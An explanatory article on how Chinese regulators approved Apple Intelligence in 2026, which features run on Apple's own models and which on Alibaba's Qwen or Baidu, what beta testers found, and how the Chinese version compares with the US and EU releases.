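Apple's insistence on using its own models probably contributed to the delay. The shorter approval route is for products built on approved Chinese models, while most of Apple's features reportedly run on Apple's models. 9to5Mac's *Baidu confirmed as China Apple Intelligence model provider, but privacy concerns mount* cites reporting by The Information that approving foreign models is not a priority for the Chinese government. Working with Alibaba would therefore have given Apple a replacement for ChatGPT, but its other features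 would still have had to go through the longer procedure.

Apple may also have had to revise and resubmit its application during those 17 months. An unfamiliar type of service, foreign models and an American applicant would each have given officials a reason to take longer. The public evidence does not show how much each contributed, and the CAC gave no reason for the delay when it published its list in July.

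## What exactly did the Chinese authorities approve?

The Chinese authorities cleared Apple Intelligence in three steps. In July 2026 the CAC registered the service for iPhones. In the autumn the industry ministry, the MIIT, added three AI models to its licence records for iPhones. On 9 November the CAC's Shanghai office announced that the registration now also covered iPads and MacBooks. None of these steps set a launch date, and none of the announcements mentioned desktop Macs, the Vision Pro headset or Siri AI.

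### The July list

The CAC posted its notice on its WeChat account on the afternoon of 15 July. 网易数码's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026) gives the title, which translates roughly as "Announcement of filing information for seven generative AI services provided on the phone". According to the copy in IT之家's *苹果 Apple 智能在列，网信部门发布 7 款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), the CAC wrote in the single sentence above the table that it and other departments were carrying out filings under the Interim Measures, and that it was publishing the details of seven new ones.

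The CAC announced these seven separately from its regular two-month batches. 网易数码 reported that the batch for May and June contained 120 services and brought the total to 988. About a thousand services had therefore completed a filing, but Apple's was among the first seven in a new category.

新浪网's *上线在即？* (2026) lists the names under which the companies filed:

| Company | Name on the list | Meaning |
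|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple智能 | Apple Intelligence |
| Huawei | 华为小艺AI大模型 | Large model for Xiaoyi, Huawei's assistant |
| Oppo | AndesGPT大模型 | AndesGPT large model |
| Vivo | vivo蓝心端侧大模型 | Lanxin on-device large model |
| Xiaomi | 小米澎湃AI | Xiaomi's Pengpai AI, or HyperAI in English |
| Samsung | 盖乐世AI | Galaxy AI |
| Nubia | 努比亚豆包手机大模型 | Phone model named after Doubao, ByteDance's AI |

Some reports, including MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026), list the seventh company as ZTE. This is the same service, because Nubia is a ZTE brand.

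All seven filings are dated 8 July 2026. Seven companies are unlikely to have passed separate reviews on the same day, which suggests that the CAC held the applications until it was ready to clear the whole category. Huawei, Oppo and Vivo had put AI on their phones before Apple, but they completed their filings for on-device services on the same day as Apple. This qualifies the claim in 新浪网's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026) that Apple was the last major brand to complete the process.

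### Who filed, and for what

Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) filed the application, according to 快科技's *国行苹果智能过审！* (2026), which also gives the scope as iPhones sold in mainland China. The application went through the Shanghai office of the CAC because the company is in Shanghai.

The CAC's decision in July was about Apple's own service. Alibaba was not the applicant, and Qwen is not one of the seven services. Qwen's part in Apple's service became public that day only because Alibaba announced it. Headlines that China had approved "Alibaba's AI for the iPhone" combined the approval with Alibaba's announcement. Apple's Shanghai company is the provider under the Interim Measures, so it presumably has to answer for the output of Apple Intelligence.

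Apple completed a full filing rather than the shorter registration. A registration should have been enough if Apple Intelligence in China only passed requests to Qwen, so the service evidently includes a model that Apple runs itself.

The filing does not show whose model that is. Apple would also have needed a filing to run its own copy of an open-weight Chinese model. According to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026), Reuters reported in August, citing people familiar with the matter, that Apple had trained a large language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. Such a model would fit the filing as well as one Apple had brought over from the US unchanged.

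### What the July filing left open

A filing allows a company to offer a service but does not require it to launch by a particular date. 网易数码 pointed out on the day of the announcement that Apple still had to name the launch date, the first features, the compatible devices and the software version. Apple opened the features to developers 17 weeks after the filing date.

The CAC also did not list the features it had examined, so several early reports could assume that Siri AI was included. But John Gruber of Daring Fireball, quoted in *Apple Intelligence to Launch in China* (2026), described the decision as the initial approval for the features Apple had announced two years earlier, not for Siri AI.

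Later events support Gruber. Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook, said in an interview in Shanghai on 15 October that the first release would not include the AI-powered Siri, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). He was describing what Apple will release, not what the CAC reviewed. But Apple had announced Siri AI only a month before the filing, so a review that began in 2025 is unlikely to have covered it. Replacing the assistant with one built on Gemini would surely also be a big enough change to require a new safety assessment.

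Even for the features the filing covered, Apple needs the Chinese government's approval for continuing updates to the AI models, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*. Elsewhere Apple can improve a model and release it with the next software update. In China the approval process could delay that update, so Chinese users may fall further behind even on features they already have.

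### The licence records of September and October

An iPhone already on sale in China had its network access licence from the MIIT, but its record included no AI model.

On 14 October the MIIT published updated records for the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, whose Chinese version is model A3721. The new record included the filing numbers of three AI services. China Daily reported that Apple had renewed its licence on 29 September. The South China Morning Post reported on 14 October that the permits also covered the iPhone 18 Pro and earlier iPhones.

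| Service | Company | Filing number |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | Apple | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 |
| Tongyi Wanxiang, for images | Alibaba | Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 |
| Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen) | Alibaba | ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 |

The first part of each number is the place where the company filed, and the second is the service's Chinese name in Latin letters. "ZhiNeng" means "intelligence". Qwen's number begins with Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba has its headquarters.

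China Daily misleadingly described the three as "newly filed". 新浪网 had already printed Apple's filing number in July, and the digits in Alibaba's two suggest they date from 2023 and 2024. The new development in the autumn was that the MIIT had entered these existing filings in the records of particular phones.

This step mattered more for Alibaba than the July list did, because it put Qwen into an official record for the iPhone. Until then, the public evidence for Qwen's role had come from Alibaba and press reports.

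No Baidu model is among the three. In July an unnamed source had told Reuters that Apple's features in China would use models from both Baidu and Alibaba, according to *Apple Intelligence to Launch in China*. Baidu may still supply search results or other services that don't need an entry in a phone's record. But if Apple were about to put Baidu's Ernie model on the iPhone alongside Qwen, its number would probably be there too.

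The permits let Apple include Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image model, but the MIIT's records do not tie it to a particular feature, so users will not necessarily get a new image generator in December. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* cites a Bloomberg report that Image Playground, Apple's own app for making pictures, would be missing from the first release.

The day after the MIIT published the records, Cook told an interviewer that Apple Intelligence "has been approved for the Chinese market", in China Daily's paraphrase. It had been approved for iPhones but not yet for Apple's other devices. Cook also expected a test version before the end of October, but it appeared a few days later.

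### The date in Apple's filing number

Apple's number contains the digits 20250616, which look like the date 16 June 2025, almost 13 months before the filing date of 8 July 2026. A misprint is unlikely because the same digits appear in reports from July, October and November.

Nobody has publicly explained the string. It could be the date the Shanghai office accepted or logged the application, with 0057 as a serial number. It cannot be the date Apple completed the filing unless the date published in July is wrong. An acceptance or logging date would roughly fit the Financial Times' June 2025 report that several applications by Apple and Alibaba had stalled. However, The Information had reported that the two companies submitted their features by February 2025, so the office would have to have logged the application months later, or Apple would have to have submitted a new one.

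If the guess is right, the formal review lasted just under 13 months, not the 17 that the press reports imply. The rest of the time would have been spent preparing or revising the application. The other six numbers on the July list can be used to check this. If they also contain dates well before 8 July 2026, the string probably records an early stage of the procedure. Otherwise, something unusual happened to Apple's application.

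### The November extension to iPads and MacBooks

On 9 November the Shanghai office of the CAC announced that the Apple Intelligence service had added two "scenarios", Apple tablets and Apple laptops, and completed the filing for them. 北京日报's *Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板和苹果笔记本电脑两类场景* (2026) reprints the announcement. The applicant was again Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), according to 凤凰网.

The office treated the extension as an addition to the existing service. Its text gives no new filing number and mentions no new features or models. Apple obtained the extension four months after the original filing, which had taken much longer. One would expect that speed if the models were largely the same and officials had already tested their answers.

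Some reports in December still described iPads and Macs as waiting for regulatory clearance, although iPads and MacBooks no longer needed clearance from the CAC. The confusion probably arose because Apple announced its Chinese launch on 31 October, nine days before the Shanghai notice, and later articles may have repeated what was true then.

The reports are still right about the Vision Pro, which is neither a tablet nor a laptop. It is less clear whether the approval covers desktop Macs. The Shanghai office used the word 笔记本电脑 (notebook computer), which, read literally, excludes the iMac, Mac mini and Mac Studio. Officials may have meant Macs in general, but Apple could apply the literal reading if it had to, because it can switch features on for some models and off for others, as it already does with older iPhones.

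The clearance has not yet made Apple Intelligence available on iPads or MacBooks. Apple planned its first public release for iPhones and had not announced a date for tablets or laptops, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. In *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026), 快科技 expected the iPad and Mac versions to follow quickly, perhaps at the same time as the iPhone version, because Apple had already been through the process once. By 7 December Apple had not confirmed this. It is unclear whether the MIIT has to amend its records for cellular iPads, as it did for iPhones.

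### Alibaba's four operating systems

Of the four operating systems that Alibaba named in July, the CAC had cleared only iOS at that point. ChannelNews noticed the difference at the time and wrote that the timing for iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro was unclear. The gap has since narrowed:

| Device and system | 15 July 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone (iOS) | CAC filing complete | MIIT permits also reported | Both in place |
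| iPad (iPadOS) | Not cleared | Not cleared | CAC filing complete |
| Mac (macOS) | Not cleared | Not cleared | CAC filing complete for laptops |
| Vision Pro (visionOS) | Not cleared | Not cleared | Not cleared |

Alibaba's statement described the companies' plans and gave no dates, so it was not false. But Alibaba published it on the same day as the CAC's list, and readers could easily assume the approval covered all four systems. An investor who assumed this in July would have expected Qwen on iPads and Macs, where Apple was not yet allowed to offer the service.

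## Which parts run on Apple's models and which on Qwen?

Most Apple Intelligence features in China run on Apple's own models, largely on the phone. Qwen handles only the requests that users pass to it from Siri, Writing Tools or Visual Intelligence, and Baidu supplies image search. Apple announced the division between its own models and Qwen on 31 October 2026 in a press release, *Apple Intelligence features are coming to users in China*. According to Constantin, the features running on Apple's models include Live Translation, Writing Tools, Visual Intelligence, Clean Up and Genmoji.

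Two of these, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, also use Qwen. According to 凤凰网, users can rewrite, proofread or summarise existing text in Writing Tools, and Qwen can write new text for them.

Some of these details are more certain than others. In the table, "confirmed" means Apple or Alibaba has said so publicly, "reported" means journalists attributed it to unnamed sources or gave no source, and "inferred" means it follows from other evidence.

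| Task | Who does it | How firmly it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, summaries, translation, Clean Up, Genmoji | Apple's own models | Confirmed |
| Running these features on the phone | Apple's on-device model | Reported for Clean Up and Live Translation, inferred for most others |
| Training a model for China | Apple, with Alibaba's support | Reported |
| Harder questions to Siri, new texts, questions about photos and documents | Qwen | Confirmed |
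| Running Qwen on remote servers | Probably Alibaba | Servers reported, operator inferred |
| Making pictures in Writing Tools | Probably Tongyi Wanxiang | Inferred |
| Finding similar pictures online | Baidu | Reported, and seen in the test version |
| Requests too heavy for the phone, on Apple's own servers | Probably not offered at first | Inferred |

### Why the July headlines gave Qwen a larger role

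Like much of the July coverage, TNW's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence* described Qwen as the model that would power Apple's features. Alibaba had promised only integration, which could also describe an optional link to a chatbot. Apple had not yet described the Chinese version, so journalists had little other information.

Apple first described the Qwen integration itself on 8 August, on a Chinese support page that explained how Mac users could connect Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools. Apple removed the page less than a day later, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026). The page presented Qwen as an extension for macOS 26.6 or later that users had to connect themselves. Apple announced the same arrangement for iPhones twelve weeks later.

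Some journalists misread the page. Lovejoy's *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China* concluded that Qwen would power Siri AI there, but the features in the article's own summary of the page don't require Siri AI. Users who opt in can get more detailed answers to some requests and can create text or images in Writing Tools. Lovejoy also wrote that Chinese law permits only Chinese models, but the Interim Measures contain no such rule.

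### Apple's model on the phone

爱范儿's *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026) describes two layers in the system announced in October. A version of the Apple Foundation Models (AFM) customised for users in mainland China runs on the phone, and Qwen runs in the cloud. Clean Up, Live Translation and several other basic features run entirely on the iPhone.

Early tests are consistent with this. DoNews' *一文看清楚：iPhone 国行 AI主要有哪些功能* relays a trial of the November test version in which an iPhone 16 Pro grew noticeably hot, especially when testers used AI features continuously. A phone heats up when it does a lot of computing itself, but this is weak evidence because test versions of iOS often run hot for other reasons. A better test would be to disconnect the phone from the internet and see which features still work.

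Apple has not published the size of its Chinese model, but the models it introduced for the rest of the world in June 2026 give a rough idea of the scale. This third generation, AFM 3, includes five models, according to 爱范儿's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026). Two of them run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion per request. The other three models run on Apple's servers, according to 爱范儿's *用了两天 iOS 27，我AI上了 Siri* (2026).

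That June article also reported that only iPhones with the A19 Pro chip could use the on-device AFM 3 models. The Chinese features work on the iPhone 15 Pro, whose chip is two generations older. Apple therefore needs a model for China that runs on older phones, probably one with about 3 billion parameters.

### The model trained with Alibaba's help

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that Apple had trained a large language model for the Chinese market. Three unnamed people said that Apple had developed the model in partnership with Alibaba and trained it with Alibaba's support, according to AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). They did not say what that support involved, and it was unclear how Apple's model would work alongside the Chinese companies' models. Neither Apple nor Alibaba responded to requests for comment.

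In August, 爱范儿 offered informed guesses about Alibaba's role. Alibaba could have prepared Chinese text for training, supplied computers, added local knowledge, trained the model to give safe answers, tested it, or generated artificial training data. Generating such data is often part of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large model's answers to a great many questions. The small model can then do some of what the large one does at a fraction of the size.

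Apple had recently developed AFM 3 with Google, using Gemini technology and Google's cloud. According to 爱范儿, Apple decided on the design, the training process and the privacy protections, while Google contributed model technology and computing power. The Chinese model may also carry Apple's name but be partly another company's work.

Nobody has said publicly whether Apple trained its model from scratch, retrained one of its existing models, or started from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. In the last case, "Apple's own model" would be partly Qwen, and the division in Apple's announcement would describe who is responsible for each model rather than where the technology came from.

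Apple seems most likely to have retrained one of its existing models. It had designed its features around its own models, and as early as February 2025 the reported plan was for Alibaba to build an on-device system that would, in MacRumors' words, "analyze and modify" them. Apple also had a good reason to retrain, because a model trained for other markets might well have failed China's safety tests.

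The China-only model in the Reuters report is probably the customised on-device model that 爱范儿 described in October, since the descriptions match. But the day before the test version came out, Hüber wrote in *Qwen-Chatbot*, a German report, that nothing more was known about the model or its role in the announced features.

According to AsiaOne, the model would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own AI model in China. Samsung was on the same July list, but several of its top phones reportedly use a Chinese company's on-device model.

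Alibaba may also filter the output of Apple's own models on the phone. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from February 2025, describes a plan to keep Apple's on-device models and add an Alibaba layer on top for this purpose. TechNode reported that code in the fifth test version of iOS 27 mentions a local company's "security mechanism" that the phone downloads and updates automatically. The code does not name the company.

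### Does Apple use its own servers in China?

It is doubtful whether the first Chinese release uses Private Cloud Compute, the Apple servers that take heavier requests elsewhere.

BGR wrote that, under the original plan, features needing a server would rely on the company that runs iCloud in China for Apple. No later account of the Chinese version mentions this arrangement, and 爱范儿 describes only the phone and Qwen. The code that TechNode reported on indicates that the phone processes requests itself and sends them to neither Apple nor the local security company. This presumably refers to Apple's own features, since the Qwen extension sends requests elsewhere.

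The features missing in China support the same conclusion. On a support page, Apple names some of the features that rely on its server models: Siri AI, Image Playground, the new photo editing tools and the use of AFM 3 Cloud in Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. None of these has been announced for China. On the same page, Apple promises users in China only "a core set" of features.

Users in China could turn on Image Playground during the accidental launch in March, but the app now relies on a server model and will reportedly be missing from the first Chinese release. If Apple has no approved servers in China to run that model, that would explain the app's absence.

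Apple's servers may still play a part. Apple's list is explicitly incomplete, and the phone might not be able to process a long document on its own. But no company has confirmed that Private Cloud Compute will handle AI requests from users in mainland China.

### What Qwen does

Siri can pass questions to Qwen, including ones about photos, PDFs and presentations. In Writing Tools, Qwen generates new content from a description. In Visual Intelligence, it answers questions about whatever the camera is pointing at.

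The writing feature is called "Compose with Qwen" in China and "Compose with ChatGPT" abroad, as 王智远 (2026), in *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果*, pointed out.

The feature can also make pictures. Apple has not said which model it uses for this, but the obvious candidate is Tongyi Wanxiang, the Alibaba image model in the iPhone's licence records. Genmoji also makes images, but it runs on Apple's models.

The version of Qwen that answers users' questions is not known. Unnamed contacts told 爱范儿 that Apple's features use several Qwen models and that these will change as Alibaba releases new ones. Baptista noted for Reuters that week that Apple's withdrawn Mac guide did not name a version either. Alibaba had just released Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

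A model of that size could not run on an iPhone. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 4.8 terabytes, many hundreds of times the memory of any phone. If the extension uses a model close to that size, its answers must come from a data centre.

### What Baidu does

In the test version, Baidu supplies the image search in Visual Intelligence. When the user points the camera at something and taps Search, Baidu finds similar pictures, according to DoNews. Baidu is the default, but shopping apps on the phone can add their own results. 爱范儿 also reports that Baidu's role is limited to this kind of search. The two accounts are not fully independent, because DoNews relays tests by APPSO, 爱范儿's sister publication. But anyone with the test version can check where the search results come from.

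Baidu's role is smaller than expected. In February 2025, MacRumors reported a plan for Baidu to handle all of Visual Intelligence, but Qwen has since taken over the questions about pictures.

Visual Intelligence now uses Baidu for image search instead of Google, which it still used during the accidental launch in March. A role limited to image search would also explain why the iPhone's licence records list no Baidu model. The tests showed no sign of Baidu's reported work on the Chinese version of Siri, and Baidu has not confirmed that work.

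### One request, step by step

Suppose a user in Shanghai is looking at an English menu and wants to know which dishes contain no seafood. DoNews uses a similar example to explain Visual Intelligence. The request would go through these steps:

1. The user holds down the camera button. The phone shows the picture with three buttons, Ask, Translate and Search. This was seen in tests.
2. The user taps Ask and enters the question. If the Qwen extension is on, the phone asks for permission before it sends anything. Apple has confirmed this.
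3. The phone sends the picture and the question to a remote server, where one of several Qwen models reads the menu and writes an answer. The use of the cloud and of several models is reported. That Alibaba runs the server is inferred.
4. The phone displays the answer.

The user chooses Qwen by tapping Ask, so Apple's own language model may play no part in this. If the user taps Translate instead, the phone probably translates with Apple's model, although Apple has confirmed this only for translation in general. If the user taps Search, the picture goes to Baidu.

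Siri determines where to send each request. It can handle "Set an alarm for seven. No, make it half past eight" on its own, including the correction. If it determines that Qwen would answer a question better, it can pass the question to Qwen with the user's consent.

The testers also found that Siri can open the separate Qwen app for errands such as shopping, sending a parcel or planning a trip. The app then uses connected services, such as Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. From that point on, Alibaba's app handles the errand, not Apple Intelligence.

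### How to make a large model fit on a phone

Developers commonly store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB. The iPhone 15 Pro has 8 GB of memory, which it also needs for iOS and the user's apps.

One solution is to train a smaller model, but even 3 billion parameters take up 6 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for most phones.

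Developers can also store each parameter less precisely, which is called quantization. The phone stores the nearest value from a short list instead of the exact number. The list has 16 values at 4 bits and only two at 1 bit. At 4 bits, the model with 3 billion parameters shrinks to 1.5 GB.

A group of four parameters might be 0.31, −0.12, 0.08 and −0.27. With 4 bits each, the 16 possible values could be spaced evenly between −0.31 and 0.31, and no parameter would be off by more than about 0.02. With 1 bit each, the phone can store only whether each parameter is positive or negative, plus one average size for the whole group, here 0.195. The four parameters become 0.195, −0.195, 0.195 and −0.195, with errors of up to 0.115, which makes the third more than twice its original size.

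A model can still work after losing a surprising amount of numerical precision, because each answer depends on many parameters and some of the errors cancel out. But quality falls quickly at very low precision, and developers usually have to retrain or adjust the model to limit the loss.

Fitting 27 billion parameters into 4 GB leaves about 1.2 bits for each parameter. Storing one of three possible values (minus, zero or plus) takes almost 1.6 bits per parameter, or about 5.3 GB in total. Storing only the sign, with one 16-bit average for every 128 parameters, takes 1.125 bits per parameter, or 3.8 GB, which fits.

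A smaller model also produces text faster, which is an advantage even when a larger one fits in memory. For each token (a short piece of text), the phone has to read all of an ordinary model's parameters from memory. If it can read 50 GB per second, a 4 GB model can produce at most about 12 tokens per second, and a 1.5 GB model about 33.

AFM 3 Core Advanced avoids part of this problem. All 20 billion parameters would take up 10 GB at 4 bits each, but the 1 to 4 billion it uses for a given request need only 0.5 to 2 GB. If the phone chooses those parameters once per request, it can leave the rest in storage, which is much larger than its memory but slower.

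### PrismML's compressed Qwen

PrismML, a start-up that grew out of Caltech, released compressed versions of an open-weight Qwen model on 14 July 2026, the day before the CAC published its list. The company said it had shrunk the 27-billion-parameter model from about 54 GB to under 4 GB, small enough to run on an iPhone 15 or newer. TNW covered the release and the approval in the same article, adding that Apple was reportedly in talks with PrismML about the technology. Readers could easily conclude that Apple would put this model on Chinese iPhones.

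The evidence is against Apple running a PrismML-compressed version of Qwen on its devices. Apple completed its filing on 8 July, six days before PrismML's release, and Chinese officials had to test the model even earlier. Apple says its features run on its own models, and according to the reports, Qwen runs in the cloud. Apple's talks with PrismML also suggest that it had not yet adopted the technology. Even if the talks lead to a deal, Apple could use PrismML's methods to compress its own models instead of Qwen.

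PrismML showed that a fairly large Qwen model can be compressed to fit on a recent phone. This makes it more plausible that Apple could one day offer Qwen, or a larger model of its own, without a server connection. But file size is not a measure of how well the compressed model answers or how quickly it would drain a phone's battery.

### Qwen3 for Apple's MLX software

Alibaba caused a similar misunderstanding in June 2025, when it released versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's free software for training and running AI models on Apple chips. Developers and researchers use MLX mostly on Macs, and it works with models from many companies.

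Alibaba's MLX release of Qwen3 made the model easier to run on Apple hardware but did not make it part of iOS. Alibaba didn't need Apple's involvement or the CAC's approval for the release, and developers inside and outside China could download the same files. BGR took the release to mean that Apple Intelligence was about to reach China with Qwen3 inside it, perhaps in iOS 18.6.

Apple released iOS 18.6 without the Chinese features, and the CAC did not register them until more than a year after the MLX release. Nothing since then has connected those Qwen3 files to the software on Chinese iPhones. BGR's article also repeated the earlier report that the on-device models would remain Apple's, and that report has proved more accurate than the article's headline.

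## What can a user in China do with it?

With iOS 27.3, an iPhone owner in mainland China can rewrite and summarise text, translate conversations, remove objects from photos, make custom emoji and ask about things in front of the camera. The phone can pass requests to Qwen to write new text or answer harder questions. As of 7 December 2026, only people running test versions could use these features.

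The best evidence of how well they work is two hands-on tests by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. It published both within about a day of the beta opening on 4 November, so Apple may have fixed some of the faults since.

### Feature by feature

**Writing Tools** can proofread, rewrite or summarise text the user selects. They can rewrite it in a friendly, formal or concise style, or turn it into key points, a list or a table. 爱范儿 tried them on a curt message asking why a plan promised for Friday had not arrived by Monday, and found that even the friendly version sounded stiff. It found the summaries about as good as those of most chatbots. The main advantage is that the tools work wherever the user can type, including in WeChat and the office apps Feishu and DingTalk.

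**Live Translation** works in Messages, phone calls and FaceTime. It also translates face-to-face conversations through AirPods 4 with noise cancellation, AirPods Pro 2 and later models, according to 凤凰网. The user first has to download a language pack of about 2 GB for each language. The testers were pleasantly surprised that, in everyday conversation, the delay was under a second and the translation was fairly accurate. Apple's worldwide support page lists eight languages besides Chinese for calls and 14 for text messages.

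**Clean Up** removes a passer-by or a piece of litter that the user circles in a photo, then fills in the background. It worked well when the object was distant, with a clear outline and a plain background. On a large area of grass and cobblestones, it left a blurred patch that clashed with the sharp picture around it. In the other test, 爱范儿 removed a bicycle next to a flower, but the flower's edge looked unnatural afterwards. The Photos app also crashed occasionally.

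**Mail, notifications and recordings.** Mail summarises messages, moves urgent ones to the top and suggests short answers, which Apple calls Smart Replies. The phone also summarises notifications, and a focus mode called Reduce Interruptions holds back the less important ones. Users can get summaries of recorded calls and of audio recordings in Notes. 爱范儿 tested this with a mock call in which two people planned a dinner, moved from hotpot to Sichuan food, and settled on a Cantonese restaurant because a friend didn't eat spicy food. The summary picked out the useful information despite the changes of plan.

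Users can search their photos by describing them, or have the phone make a short memory film from them. One tester could not find either feature in the beta. The other said that the phone must first index the user's photos, which can take a day or two, and that notification summaries also have to wait for indexing. The first tester probably looked before indexing had finished.

**Genmoji.** The user describes an emoji, such as a panda in glowing sunglasses drinking an iced Americano, and the phone draws it.

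With **Visual Intelligence**, users can ask about an object, translate text or search for similar pictures. On one tester's phone, the search options included Baidu, the shopping app Dewu and Guitar Wiz, a little-known app for looking up guitar chords. 爱范儿 concluded that any developer could probably adapt an app to appear there.

**Siri.** Users can type to Siri instead of speaking by double-tapping the bar at the bottom of the screen. Siri handles simple questions, settings and corrections, but it still had trouble with roundabout wording and could not carry out two tasks from one sentence. The testers found its control over the phone much the same as the old Siri's.

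### Did Apple leave out Genmoji or limit text generation?

In October, Bloomberg reported that "the newer version of Genmoji" would be missing in China and that text generation would be limited, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*. Three weeks later, TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) listed Genmoji among the beta's features.

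The two reports can both be right about Genmoji, because the testers made emoji with it and Bloomberg was describing only the newer version. Apple's support page also lists Genmoji among the features that have worked since iOS 26, the previous year's system.

The limit on text generation most likely refers to a newer tool, Write with Siri. Outside China, iOS 27 users can have the tool write text or comment on their own writing in any app, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seeds Third iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 Betas to Developers* (2026). Users in China get the older Writing Tools, which only rework existing text, and can generate new text with Apple Intelligence only if they turn on the Qwen extension.

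Bloomberg probably did not mean a cap on the number of texts. Apple sets daily limits on some features that run on its servers, but its examples do not include Writing Tools.

### Three requests to Qwen

**A question to Siri.** One tester asked Siri to plan a four-day trip to Jiuzhaigou, a national park in Sichuan. The steps are:

1. The user types or speaks the request.
2. Siri cannot plan the trip itself, so it asks for permission to pass the question to Qwen. If the user refuses, Siri gives no answer.
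3. The user agrees and signs in.
4. Qwen's answer appears after seven or eight seconds.

The answer came quickly, but its suggestions for hotels and sights were so brief that the tester considered it a rough outline at best, and much worse than the answer Qwen's own app gave to the same question. The test does not show why, but Apple or Alibaba may have set the extension to give short answers, or the extension may use a weaker model than the app.

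Users can sign in through Apple or with an existing Qwen account, according to China Daily. The beta prompted the tester to log in to a Qwen account, and MacRumors reported that Apple's withdrawn August guide for Macs also required users to have their own Qwen account, so Apple may have added the option to sign in through Apple later.

Siri can also take users to Alibaba's Qwen app. When a tester asked what a flight from Guangzhou to Shanghai cost, Siri showed Qwen's answer with a button that opened the app.

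A user can ask Qwen to rewrite a document. Suppose an employee has written a blunt note telling the boss to hire more people or cut the workload because this month's targets are impossible. The employee opens Writing Tools, chooses "Compose with Qwen", and requests a tactful report that keeps the core demand. The phone shows a permission prompt before it sends the document to Qwen, which then writes the new version.

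Apple's own rewriting tool could make the same note friendlier, but it offers only a few fixed styles. With Qwen, the user can also specify what the text must contain, how long it should be or who will read it. Qwen can write new text too, and it can make pictures.

A user can **"Ask Qwen" through the camera**. For example, to find out what is in a skincare product and what it is for, a shopper holds down the camera button, points the phone at the product, taps "Ask", enters the question and gives permission. Qwen then answers.

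The answer may depend on which side of the package faces the camera. If the ingredient list is visible, Qwen can read it. Otherwise Qwen has to recognise the product and rely on what it has learned about that product, which is riskier for someone with an allergy.

### Which phones and accounts qualify?

Users need an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, Air or Duo, or any model from the iPhone 16 series onwards. The first beta was a 12 GB download, and the language packs for Live Translation need additional space.

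The phone and Siri must be set to the same supported language, such as simplified Chinese. If the user changes Siri's language, Apple Intelligence may stop working until the phone has downloaded the new language.

Before the launch, Apple Intelligence did not work at all on iPhones bought in mainland China, even abroad. On iPhones bought elsewhere, it was unavailable only when the owner was in mainland China and also had an Apple account registered there. A Shanghai resident with a phone bought in Hong Kong could use Apple Intelligence at home with a Hong Kong account, but only outside the mainland with a mainland account.

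Apple says people who already own supported devices bought in mainland China will be able to activate the Chinese features once these are available.

### What is missing?

The biggest omission is Siri AI, which can use what is on the screen and the user's personal information, and can act across apps. The separate Siri app is also missing. As an example of what people want from such an assistant, 爱范儿 describes taking the restaurant address a friend has just sent, adding it to tonight's calendar, and checking the travel time from work. Siri in the Chinese beta cannot do this.

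爱范儿 doubts that Siri AI would change daily life in China much in the short term even if Apple could offer it. Many people there organise their lives in WeChat, the delivery app Meituan and Feishu, and an assistant without access to those apps would have data on only part of what its user is doing. The site also noted that most users abroad had been lukewarm about Siri AI.

Apple is also withholding the other features it introduced in 2026 while it works through China's regulatory requirements. They include:

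- photo tools that change the perspective of a picture or extend it beyond its edges, and an improved Clean Up
- the redesigned Image Playground
- a Safari feature that sorts open tabs by topic
- automatic proofreading
- calendar events, reminders and shortcuts that users create by describing them

Some older features may be missing too. 凤凰网's detailed list of the beta's features omits Image Wand, which turns sketches into pictures, and the tool that makes backgrounds for Messages. Apple could still include them in the public release.

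### How does this compare with the US and the EU?

iPhone owners in the EU do not have Siri AI either. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors. In Apple's *macOS 27*, the company said that because of this law it could not ship Siri AI in the EU with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27. Hüber drew the comparison with China the day before the beta opened.

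The situations in China and the EU are otherwise different. Users in the EU can use Siri AI on Macs, Apple Watches and the Vision Pro, as iClarified (2026) reported in June. They can also use Apple's other new features on iPhones and iPads, including the photo tools and Image Playground.

| Feature | US | EU | Mainland China, iOS 27.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, summaries, Live Translation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
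| Clean Up | Improved version | Improved version | Earlier version |
| Genmoji | Yes | Yes | Yes, but reportedly not the newer version |
| Image Playground | Yes | Yes | Reportedly no |
| Outside chatbot | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Qwen |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | Yes, as a beta | No | No |
| Siri AI on Mac, Watch and Vision Pro | Yes, as a beta | Yes, as a beta | No |
| Other 2026 features | Yes | Yes | No |
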